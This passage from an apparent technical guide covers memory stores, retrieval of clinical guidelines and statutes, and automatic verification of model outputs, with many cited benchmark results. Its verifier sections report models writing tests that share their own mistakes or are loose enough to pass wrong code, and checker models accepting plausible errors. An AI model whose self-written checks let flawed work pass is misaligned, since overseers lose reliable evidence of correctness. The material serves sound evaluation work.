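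One conflict can also signal a larger change. *RegimeCouncil* (2026) distinguishes between a single outdated fact and a shift that affects the whole store. If the metformin dose in the assistant's notes no longer matches the chart because the patient has been in hospital, the other drugs in those notes may be wrong too, so it would make sense to reload the whole list instead of correcting one line.

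The clinic's choice can depend on the type of fact. The harness reads doses and allergies from the chart. When a doctor states a new preferred note format, a fixed rule replaces the old one. A model looks for implied changes, such as the ibuprofen advice, but until a clinician has looked at a record, the model can only mark it as needing verification. The clinic decides separately whether the assistant should recheck a remembered fact just before acting on it.

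The operator also has to test that retired records disappear from searches. Murshed found that Graphiti, the open-source software behind the memory system Zep, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks and put the current fact first for only 34.7% of the questions. Making the search use the marks raised this to 83.3% without changing what was stored.

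Operators should normally keep retired records rather than delete them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, PACMI, which kept old records, answered every question about the past correctly, while a system in which a model overwrote them answered only 42% correctly. Keeping the old record also lets operators undo a mistaken retirement. If the September letter turns out to contain a copying error, the clinic can restore the 500 mg dose with its original date and the name of the doctor who ordered it.

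## Supplying guidelines, laws and other reference documents with each question

The clinic's assistant now has the patient's correct metformin dose and a record of the penicillin allergy. To answer which antibiotic suits a sinus infection in a patient with that allergy and weakening kidneys, it also needs the clinic's antibiotic guideline. Reference retrieval, which engineers usually call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), finds the relevant passages in such documents and adds them to the context with the question.

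Reference collections and memory stores use similar search software, but a memory store fills up through use, while a reference collection contains only documents that someone at the clinic has chosen. Each document has an edition and a date. When a new guideline appears, the clinic can replace the whole document, rerun its test questions and go back to the old edition if something breaks. The review *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* recommends testing such systems after guideline updates, and checking their source coverage and citations, before doctors use them for live decisions. Every call searches the same documents, so one outdated page can affect every patient.

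### From a guideline to a cited answer

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) presents a complete pipeline for a 156-page German guideline on oral cancer. The pipeline's main steps are typical.

1. Splitting. A program extracts the text and cuts it into passages of about 400 tokens, following the document's own structure. Neighbouring passages overlap by 64 tokens, so a short sentence at a boundary stays whole in at least one of them.
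2. Indexing. The program computes a vector for each passage and also builds a keyword index.
3. Searching. The question goes to both indexes. If a passage ranks r₁ in the vector search and r₂ in the keyword search, its combined score is 1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂). A passage in third and first place scores 0.032 and beats one in first and fortieth place, which scores 0.026.
4. Re-ranking. A slower model reads the question together with each of the top 20 passages and scores how well they match. The vector search can't do this, because it computed the passages' vectors before anyone asked the question.
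5. Selecting. The harness puts the five best passages into the context.
6. Answering. The model writes its answer, ideally citing the passage behind each statement.

An operator should let the system decline to answer when no passage scores above a set level. The harness can then report that the collection doesn't cover the question. Without this option, the model may answer from its weights, and the reader may assume that the answer came from a guideline.

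Splitting a document into pieces can separate a rule from its exception. For example, one paragraph of the clinic's guideline might recommend amoxicillin for sinusitis and the next might give the alternative for patients allergic to penicillin. If the two paragraphs end up in different pieces, the search may return only the first. STARA, a research tool for searching statutes, reduces this risk by tracking the law's hierarchy and adding the relevant definitions, cross-references and parent provisions to each piece of text.

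### Four ways to get a wrong answer

The search can miss the right passage. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), one question was whether poison ivy can spread from person to person. The search returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name, and Llama-3.1 then described the character.

As with stored facts, the model can also fail to use a passage the search found. In the clinic, the draft might give the standard dose even though the context includes the guideline's page on lower doses for patients with weak kidneys.

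A model may use the right kind of passage but misapply it. In an example from Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o without retrieval judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL normal. When it was given a retrieved passage that put the upper limit at 25, it called the level abnormal, although that limit didn't fit the case.

Finally, a model can accurately report a passage that is out of date. The latest edition of Michigan's unemployment law still contains a formula that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. When researchers asked how the state calculates weekly benefits, STARA quoted that formula. Models readily follow outdated text, so replacing old editions isn't enough. The operator also has to remove or label expired rules in current documents.

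### When the guideline has changed

Retrieval most obviously helps when a rule changes after a model's training. On 29 March 2024, the World Health Organization replaced its 2015 guideline on chronic hepatitis B. Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM-Based Treatment Recommendations*, tested GPT-4 on the new guideline within a week of its release. They wrote five short patient cases for which the old and new editions give different advice. One patient is a 36-year-old man with raised liver enzymes and a viral level of 3,000 units per millilitre, which is below the 2015 treatment threshold of 20,000 but above the new threshold of 2,000.

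GPT-4 answered each case twice, once from its weights alone and once with the complete new guideline attached as a PDF. Seven physicians judged whether the answers agreed with the new guideline, and agreement rose from 51% without the PDF to 91% with it. Without the PDF, GPT-4 mostly gave the 2015 advice.

The study is small, with five vignettes and 35 judgements in each condition. The researchers chose cases in which older knowledge would fail, so the 40-point gain doesn't apply to medical questions in general. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may have learned the 2024 guideline in training, but their knowledge will be out of date when the next edition appears. The test also left out much of the difficulty of retrieval, because the researchers had already picked the right document.

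### When the search finds too little

Kim and colleagues tested the whole process on a much larger scale. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B each answered 200 questions, once with 16 retrieved passages and once without. Half of the questions came from real patients, and half resembled those in the US medical licensing exam. The passages came from a collection that combined PubMed, a database of biomedical articles, with Wikipedia, textbooks, clinical guidelines and teaching articles. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements about the resulting 800 answers.

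| Stage | Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Retrieved passages that were relevant | 22% | 22% |
| Search | Essential facts that the passages supported | 33% | 33% |
| Selection | Relevant passages that the model cited | 49% | 28% |
| Selection | Cited passages that were relevant | 41% | 43% |
| Answer | Change in answers free of factual errors | −6.0 points | −1.0 point |
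| Answer | Change in essential facts included | −0.4 points | −5.4 points |

For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Retrieval made both models slightly worse on average, and the detailed results suggest why. When GPT-4o cited a passage that supported an essential fact, it included such facts 3.5 points more often than it had without retrieval. When no passage supported the fact, it included it 2.1 points less often, perhaps because the other passages distracted it. Let u be the share of essential facts for which the model finds and uses support. Ignoring passages it receives but doesn't cite, retrieval makes answers more complete only if

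3.5u > 2.1(1 − u)

This requires u to be above about 0.38. The search supported only 33% of the essential facts, so GPT-4o would have stayed below that threshold even if it had used every relevant passage. For Llama, the same rough calculation gives a threshold of about 0.50.

Kim and colleagues then added two steps. In one, a filter removes irrelevant passages before the model sees them. In the other, the model drafts an answer, which becomes a new search query. A draft about poison ivy would probably mention a rash, which should lead the search to the plant. On one set of exam questions, searching with the draft raised the share of passages that the filter classified as relevant from 13% to 32%.

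Neither step helped consistently by itself, but together they raised Llama's accuracy from 52.8% to 64.8% on one difficult set of exam questions and from 13.6% to 21.8% on another. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same two sets, and nothing on three sets where it already did well. These figures come from the best of six settings for the number of passages, so an operator choosing one in advance can expect somewhat smaller gains. The filter also needed training on the experts' judgements. GPT-4o kept only 32% of the relevant passages when it was asked to filter them without that training.

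The search does much better with a small, well-chosen collection. Vollmer and colleagues wrote 50 questions about their single guideline, and their pipeline's recall was 92% when it retrieved five passages. They also compared five models with and without retrieval. A judge model that wasn't told which answers had used retrieval flagged made-up or contradictory content in 42% of answers without retrieval and 4% of answers with it. Retrieval raised accuracy by 0.64 points on a five-point scale. Most of that gain came from the three weaker models, while the gains for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 were small and not statistically significant.

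Three surgeons also scored the answers and found a similar gain in accuracy. However, they could tell which answers had used retrieval 98.5% of the time, even after the researchers removed the citations, so their expectations may have influenced the scores. The same clues may have affected the judge model's scores. The answer key came from the March 2021 edition of the guideline, so the scoring favoured a system that could read it and would have penalised a model for giving newer and better advice.

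The two studies differ in many ways, but the documents each one searched probably explain much of the contrast. The clinic's assistant will retrieve better passages from the few guidelines its doctors follow than from all of PubMed and Wikipedia.

### Tests of legal research tools

Lawyers can't usually narrow the collection that far, because the rule they need may be in any of thousands of statutes and court decisions. Companies that sell legal research tools have long offered retrieval as the solution, and some promised hallucination-free citations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Stanford researchers tested three tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4 without legal retrieval. In the paper's 2024 preprint, Lexis+ AI answered 65% of queries accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. Both companies have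 since released newer products, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

*VLAIR* (2025), by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, reports more favourable results. The company put 200 US legal research questions to three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT and to lawyers who could use any tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, source quality for 40% and presentation for 10%. The AI products scored 74–78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

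The specialist products were 78–81% accurate and ChatGPT 80%. ChatGPT was searching the open web, so this comparison doesn't show how accurate it would have been without search. The specialist databases did lead to better sources, with scores about 6 points higher on average. On questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average, although ChatGPT's didn't fall. The results may make the industry look better than it is, because companies could withdraw before publication. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private.

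The next Stanford test, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), did include Westlaw and Lexis. It consisted of 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a given state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. The answer key came from a survey that government attorneys spend more than six months compiling.

| System | Correct answers | Existing provisions found | "Yes" answers that were right |
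|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| Best general-purpose retrieval system from an earlier test | 66% | 81% | 57% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |
| STARA, with a corrected answer key | 92% | 89% | 94% |

Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw AI answered "yes" far too often. When asked which states can deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, it cited laws about child support. Lexis+ AI missed most of the provisions, and half of its answers to 24 questions changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

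The last row of the table shows a problem with the answer key. STARA gave 181 "yes" answers that the key marked wrong, but in 135 of them it had found a real provision that the attorneys had missed. The researchers made this correction only for STARA, which some of them had helped to develop. In a sample of three questions, the same check would have changed 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false positives and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 to correct answers, so a full correction would probably not eliminate the gap between these tools and STARA. Westlaw's tool also accepts only 300 characters per query, which forced the researchers to shorten the background to each question.

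General-purpose models with search tools now do this work too. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 open-ended questions written by practising attorneys. The models could search the web and court decisions for up to three hours per question. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every element the attorneys required and its citations passed a check. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9% correct. On 5 November 2026, newer models led Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* leaderboard (2026), with Gemini 4 Carbon at 55.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 and two others at 55.3%.

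Even the best model therefore gets something essential wrong or leaves it out in more than four out of ten answers. Questions that require a lawyer to reconcile several authorities are the hardest. The 13 models got 20.4% of these fully right, compared with 29.9% of the other questions. Retrieval can give a model two conflicting decisions, but the model still has to work out which one governs the case.

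These percentages don't establish a trend. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that studies of legal AI measure different tasks, and that each covers particular tools at one point in time.

### What a citation establishes

Models cite sources unreliably when they work only from their weights. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* found that GPT-5 reached expert level on an orthopaedic exam but made up or misrepresented a third of its references. This happened with both right and wrong answers. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study in which the rate of false citations didn't fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models.

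Retrieval gives the model real documents to cite, but those documents may not support its claims. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking Westlaw's and Lexis's AI tools about legal principles, such as whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The answers sounded reasonable and cited cases, but the cases didn't support them.

A passage can also support a claim without being the right authority for it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a source has to justify the statement for the relevant jurisdiction, date, court and stage of proceedings. Medical citations have similar limits. A doctor who followed the link to the 2015 hepatitis guideline would find the treatment threshold of 20,000 there, but that wouldn't show that the guideline is the right one to apply.

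Valid citations also don't show that an answer is complete. One question in *Legal Research Bench* concerns a Virginia haulage company that has stopped paying for two leased trailers with broken refrigeration. Drozdov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight valid authorities but missed one required element, while Kimi K2.6 included every required element but cited nothing.

In medicine, too, statements with relevant citations were only slightly more likely to be true. In Kim and colleagues' tests, 97.1% of GPT-4o's statements were true when it cited a relevant passage, and 95.2% were true when it cited an irrelevant one. GPT-4o could evidently have stated most of these facts without the passages, and it cited whatever passage was available. The irrelevant passages would not have helped a doctor check the statements.

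Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) write in *RADE* that "retrieval is not proof". A citation is useful mainly because it lets someone check the claim quickly. This works best if it leads to the exact passage and shows the edition and date, because few doctors will search a 156-page PDF between patients. Software can do part of this checking, but someone has to do the rest. Lawyers who didn't check their citations have filed invented cases in court.

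### What current models gain from retrieval

How much reference documents help depends first on what the model already knows. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* (Wang and Chen, 2026) tested models on recommendations from the American Heart Association without showing them the guidelines. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 97% right, which leaves little room for improvement. The test was probably easy, since the reported figures suggest that the correct answer was nearly always "yes". On questions from systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, GPT-5 scored only 67.8%. It got 79.1% right when the review had more than 100 citations and 59.1% when it had fewer than ten. Supplying the top three articles from a PubMed search improved accuracy by 23%.

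Retrieval should therefore help most with material that is obscure, recent or private. The clinic's antibiotic guideline may be all three. It might differ from the national one because of local resistance to certain drugs, and no model will have been trained on it.

Two recent comparisons in law give very different results. Drozdov and colleagues reran all 13 models without tools, allowing a single reply. The table shows four of them.

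| Model | Fully correct, without tools | Fully correct, with tools | Partial credit, without tools | Partial credit, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.7% | 42.9% | 63.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.8% | 40.0% | 57.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.5% | 20.8% | 60.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.2% | 12.6% | 42.6% | 68.0% |

Strong models gained more than weak ones, the opposite of what happened with the German cancer guideline. In that test the pipeline chose the passages, whereas here the model chose what to search for and read. More searching didn't mean better answers, as Kimi K2.6 used 112 tool calls per question and got 15.5% fully right, while Claude Opus 4.8 used about 29 calls. The comparison probably overstates the effect of retrieval, because the models without tools also couldn't work in several steps and had to cite sources from memory.

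Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBam*, found much smaller gains. They had seven models write full legal opinions on 81 practice cases for the German state law exam and tried eight retrieval setups. The largest gain was 4.1 points out of 100, and for three of the models no setup made a significant difference. The search found at most 24% of the statutes cited in the reference solutions, but even when the researchers supplied nearly all of those statutes directly, scores rose by only 2 to 6 points.

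The tasks may explain the difference. A German exam opinion has to identify every issue in the case and argue each one through, and the model solutions average about 7,000 words. A model given the text of a statute still has to work out how to apply it to the facts. The American questions more often depend on finding a particular decision or exception, which a search can supply.

An operator can copy the design of *GPBam* to find out whether wrong answers come from its search or from how the model uses the passages. The clinic could ask the model 100 of its doctors' questions with no documents, then with the passages its search returns, and then with the correct passages, picked by a pharmacist. If the third set of answers is much better than the second, the clinic should work on the search. A better search won't fix answers that are still wrong when the model has the correct passages.

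## Checking outputs automatically before they are used

A model can draft the wrong prescription even with the right patient record and guideline page in its context, so a verifier checks the draft before anyone uses it. The harness holds back any draft the verifier flags and releases the rest.

### Catches and false alarms

To judge a verifier, an operator needs to know both its catch rate, which is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of correct answers it flags. A verifier that flagged every answer would catch every error, but it would be useless because it wouldn't separate wrong answers from correct ones.

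Suppose the clinic's assistant gives 1,000 answers, and 5% are wrong. The verifier flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Released | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Of the 865 released answers, 10 are wrong, or about 1.2%. But the clinic has to handle the 135 flagged answers, 13.5% of the total, and only about 30% of those are wrong.

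If e is the error rate before checking, d the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, then

error rate among released answers = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

share of flagged answers that are wrong = ed / [ed + (1 − e)f]

The second formula implies that as the assistant improves, a flagged answer is less likely to be wrong. If only 1% of the answers were wrong, the same verifier would flag 107 answers, of which only 8 would be wrong.

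### What a verdict can rest on

The table lists six kinds of verifier, starting with those that depend least on a model's judgement.

| Verifier | Input | Procedure | Output | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule or calculation in code | Fields of the draft, such as drug and dose | A program applies a fixed test | Pass, or the rule that the draft breaks | Anything nobody wrote a rule for |
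| Comparison with a system of record | Statements in the draft, and the patient's chart | A program or model looks up the matching entries | Supported or not supported | Omissions, and errors in the chart |
| Citation test | A claim and the passage it cites | A model judges whether the passage supports the claim | Supported or not supported | A passage on the right topic that doesn't prove the claim |
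| Agreement among samples | The same question, asked many times | A program counts the answers | The share that agree | Errors the model makes every time |
| Second model | The question and the draft | A different model looks for mistakes | A verdict or a list of faults | Errors both models make |
| Self-review | The question and the draft | The same model looks for mistakes | A verdict or a revised draft | The model's own misconceptions |

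### Checks in code

A check in code, such as the allergy check or the approval token for renewals, takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. However, it is only as good as the rule it applies, and models increasingly write these checks themselves.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) looked at engineering programs that failed even though the models had tested them before submission. In 28.5% of the failures, the program and the test's expected result contained the same mistake. Kimi K3, for example, misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both. In another 4.4%, the test was too loose. GPT-5.6 Luna's test allowed an error larger than the movement the program was supposed to calculate, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. The study counts only failures, so these figures don't show how often the models' tests caught a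 mistake before submission.

People make this mistake too. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue in which two calculations were meant to check each other, but both imported their category definitions from the same file. A correction then put two codes in the wrong category, which affected 42 objects, and the check still passed. The clinic's allergy check should therefore take its drug classes from a maintained drug database rather than from a list the assistant wrote.

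### Comparison with the chart

A consultation note contains dozens of statements, so software must first split it into pieces small enough to look up, such as "metformin, 500 mg twice a day, since June". *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) did this with summaries of hospital stays. A program compared each statement with the patient's structured record and labelled it "Supported" or "Not Supported", and a clinician then reviewed the labels. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) also checks generated clinical text against electronic health records.

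This kind of check can't detect what a note leaves out. Every statement in a summary could match the chart even if the summary omits the penicillin allergy, which is why the experts who graded the hospital summaries scored completeness separately from accuracy. A statement can also be true but missing from the chart, for example because the patient first mentioned it that morning, so the clinic should treat "not found" as a question for the doctor rather than an error.

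### Whether a passage supports a claim

Code can do part of a citation check by testing whether a link opens and whether a quoted sentence appears in the document. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers backed by quotations, also checks whether every claim has a quotation and whether the quotation is enough to prove it. Deciding whether a quotation proves a claim takes judgement, so operators usually give that task to a model.

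Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight models as judges on 624 pairs of claims and sources, many with deliberate errors. One claim described the Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant, but it defines the series as an infinite sum, so it does not support the claim.

The judges' F1 scores for deciding whether a source supported a claim ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were within the margin of error. F1 combines two errors, good citations rejected and bad citations accepted, into one number. About 115 of the 624 claims were supported, so a judge that scored 0.75 and made equal numbers of the two errors would reject about 29 good citations and accept about 29 bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.75 and GPT-5-mini scored 0.71, although Opus cost roughly 23 times as much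 per decision. Judges with similar scores differed in how readily they accepted citations, so the operator should measure both kinds of error on its own documents.

A citation checker can repair citations as well as reject them. *AtomCite* (2026) describes a system that compares each claim with an image of the cited page and corrects the citation if it fails the check. This raised citation precision from 34.3% to between 87% and 90%. Page images worked better than text extracted from the pages, which may matter for a clinic whose guidelines contain many tables.

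### Agreement among repeated samples

How often a model repeats an answer can be a poor guide to whether that answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% over all the questions, so strong agreement gave an operator almost no information about whether the answer was right.

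The smaller GPT-4.1 mini did better when it reasoned step by step. It was wrong 42% of the time overall and 28% of the time when its samples agreed strongly. Agreement was also generally a better sign of a correct answer on competition maths problems, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999 and a model is less likely to repeat a wrong answer by chance. A clinic using this method could ask the model for the dose instead of asking whether a proposed dose is safe.

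These are old models, but a smaller test on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, also found overconfidence in the strongest one. Repeated sampling can expose a model's random slips but not a mistaken belief, because the model will repeat that in every sample.

### A second model as checker

A second model used as a checker may not make the same mistake as the first, but it can still accept a convincing one. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had small open models solve maths problems with known answers, then asked GPT-4o mini to judge each solution without seeing the correct answer. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a more capable model with 14 billion, whose mistakes were more plausible. An operator who upgrades the assistant but keeps the old checker may therefore catch a smaller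 share of its mistakes.

On a harder set of problems, GPT-4.1, a stronger checker, accepted only about 5% of the wrong solutions, compared with 42% for GPT-4o mini. But it flagged 46% of all solutions when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the correct ones.

Rajput and colleagues also used the checker's verdicts to estimate how many wrong answers reached users. The estimate stayed near 3% even though they were retraining the small model on corrected answers during the test, which made it worse. The true figure ranged from 14% to 32%. An operator can't learn what a verifier misses from the verifier's own verdicts, so someone has to grade a sample of the released answers independently.

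Having two different models review an output can catch more errors than having the model that wrote it review it twice. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a model logged as Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by another developer's model found 56.7%. This was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than the author model reviewing its own work. The study's records also have gaps, and Song excluded one run because it was unclear whether the model's findings had been edited.

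### A model that reviews its own work

For several years, the standard finding was that self-review didn't improve reasoning. Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often failed to improve their answers without outside feedback, and *AhaPro* (2026) notes that models sometimes changed correct answers to wrong ones. Some of the more favourable results from that period depended on telling the model which answers were wrong.

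Since then, developers have trained models to correct themselves, and newer tests show that the benefit depends heavily on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer questions, then review and revise their answers. On logic problems whose solutions are easy to test, the review removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% without spoiling any correct answers. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model fixed 12.75% of all answers but spoiled 13.25%, more than a third of those it had originally got right. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model on these questions, fixed 4.0% and spoiled 2.9%.

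If a model is right a share a of the time, and a review fixes a share g of its wrong answers and spoils a share h of its correct ones, accuracy improves only if

(1 − a)g > ah

When an assistant is right 95% of the time, a review that fixes half of the wrong answers still lowers overall accuracy if it spoils more than about 2.6% of the correct ones. The errors that a more accurate assistant still makes may also be harder to fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study in which stronger models corrected a smaller share of their own errors than weaker models did. It is usually safer for the review to flag a draft and leave the text unchanged until a record or a person confirms the mistake.

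Self-review is especially weak when checking an answer is as hard as producing it. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on questions about medical images. The models accepted 71% of wrong answers on average, and all six were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models. Having the model solve the problem again without seeing its first answer didn't help much, because in 79% of cases it repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it.

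Asking a narrower question worked better. The researchers had the model identify one visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then asked a fresh session to look only for that detail. This caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also rejected 12.1% of the correctly accepted ones. The models had about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may do better.

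*VeriHarness* (2026) explains that the same model can still be a useful checker because, in a separate context, it can concentrate on one claim and look up evidence that the first attempt missed. In the clinic, asking the model to "find the latest kidney result and compare it with the dose table" would direct it to evidence that could prove the draft wrong, while "check this prescription" would leave it to repeat its earlier reasoning.

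### Adding another check

The verifier in the clinic example missed 10 of the 50 wrong answers. Suppose the clinic adds a second verifier, which also flags 10% of the correct answers that reach it. If it catches 80% of errors, independently of the first, only 2 wrong answers get through. But the first verifier has already missed these 10 answers, so they may be unusually hard to detect. If the second verifier catches only 30% of them, 7 get through.

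| | One check | Two independent checks | Second check catches only 30% of what the first missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers missed | 20% | 4% | 14% |
| Error rate among released answers | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Correct answers flagged | 95 | about 181 | about 181 |
| Share of all answers flagged | 13.5% | 22.9% | 22.4% |

In the last column, the clinic nearly doubles its false alarms to stop three more errors.

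Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, extends this reasoning to longer chains of checks. Let α be the chance that a check accepts a particular wrong answer, which is low for obvious errors and high for subtle ones. The share of wrong answers that survive k checks is the average of αᵏ, not the kth power of the average α. In one of Han's examples, half of the answers are wrong before checking. The first check catches 70% of the errors, the second catches 49% of those that remain, and the third catches 38% of those still left. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times the 0.24% expected if each check independently caught 70% of errors.

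Extra checks can't remove errors that would pass any check. Suppose 5% of the assistant's answers are wrong before checking, and 10% of those wrong answers would pass any check. Then at least 0.5% of the accepted answers will be wrong, no matter how many checks the clinic adds.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Errors made by models from different developers are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of results and 60% on another, at least about twice the baseline rate. Pairs from the same developer agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models, which operators would normally choose.

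Voting among models helps less when they make the same mistakes. On a test of Colombian law, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

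Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose models that fail differently in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected open-ended answers from 38 models and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' texts together, which indicates how many patterns the texts share. They compared the models' errors on ten other tests, using a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is the maximum. Average agreement was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar. Whether the answers had similar meanings made almost no difference. An operator could use this method to choose a second model, but even the least similar pairs shared errors more often than chance would predict.

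Shared errors also affect which answers to check. Checking the cases in which models disagree works when their mistakes are unrelated, but when models share errors, checking unanimous answers can catch more errors. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates what happens when a shared failure affects 10% of cases and makes each model 90% likely to be wrong in those cases. The majority is then wrong in 11.75% of all cases. If about a quarter of the cases can be checked, checking the closest votes first lowers the error rate to 9.98%, and checking at random lowers it to 9.41%. Checking unanimous votes first lowers it to 6.73%, because almost a quarter of them are wrong.

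Han concludes that operators should base checks on different evidence instead of adding more checks of the same kind. The reasoning that led one model to propose amoxicillin might well mislead another model, but it is unlikely to mislead a program that reads the allergy list.

### Rechecking a stored fact before acting on it

An assistant also relies on facts in its memory store, and checking every one before every action would be slow. Most methods choose which facts to check based on each fact's age, source or confidence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, argue that the choice should also depend on the planned action. Their example is a shipping address stored 60 days ago. An assistant can reasonably use it to send routine printed documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable.

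The reasoning is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the stored fact is wrong, and acting on a wrong fact causes H points of harm. Declining to act costs 20 points. A check costs 1 point and gives the right result 95% of the time. The expected costs are then:

- Act without checking: 0.05H
- Decline: 20
- Check, and act only if the check confirms the fact: 2.9 + 0.0025H

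The last line adds 1 for the check, 1.9 for declining when the check contradicts the fact (0.095 × 20), and 0.05 × 0.05 × H for the harm when the check wrongly confirms it. Acting has the lowest total when H is below about 61, and checking has the lowest between 61 and 6,840. Above that, declining without checking is best, because even a confirmed fact leaves too much risk. In the clinic, a weight recorded in March might be good enough for a routine form, but a drug dose based on weight would call for checking the chart.

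Wang and colleagues built this rule into a program called AMV-Guard. It lists the facts an action depends on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and runs a check only when the result could change the decision. They tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated set of tools for tasks such as sending messages, after secretly changing some of the agent's stored facts.

| Policy | Harmful actions approved | Average cost of checks | Cases in which an approved action went ahead |
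|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.7% | 0 | 100% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% |
| Choose checks with a fixed policy | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% |

AMV-Guard's checks cost 34% less than the fixed policy's, and both policies completed every safe action the agent first proposed. Harmful actions still got through when everything was checked, perhaps because some facts in the test could not be checked and some checks gave wrong results.

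The zero covers only harm from bad stored facts. When errors in the agent's plans are included, 7.0% of cases ended in harm. When the researchers transferred the core of the method to AppWorld, it approved harmful actions in 7.9% of cases, and the agent completed 28.0% of its tasks, compared with 35.5% when the agent always acted. The program can check only the facts it has listed, so if it doesn't list the patient's weight as something a dose depends on, it won't check the weight. Someone at the clinic also has to decide how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

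### Keeping the verdict with the record

A verifier can also test new records before they enter the store. Normally the store keeps or rejects the record and discards the verdict. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) saves the verdict with the record so that later searches can use it. Its records are lessons an agent draws from its own tasks, such as how to find a setting on a website.

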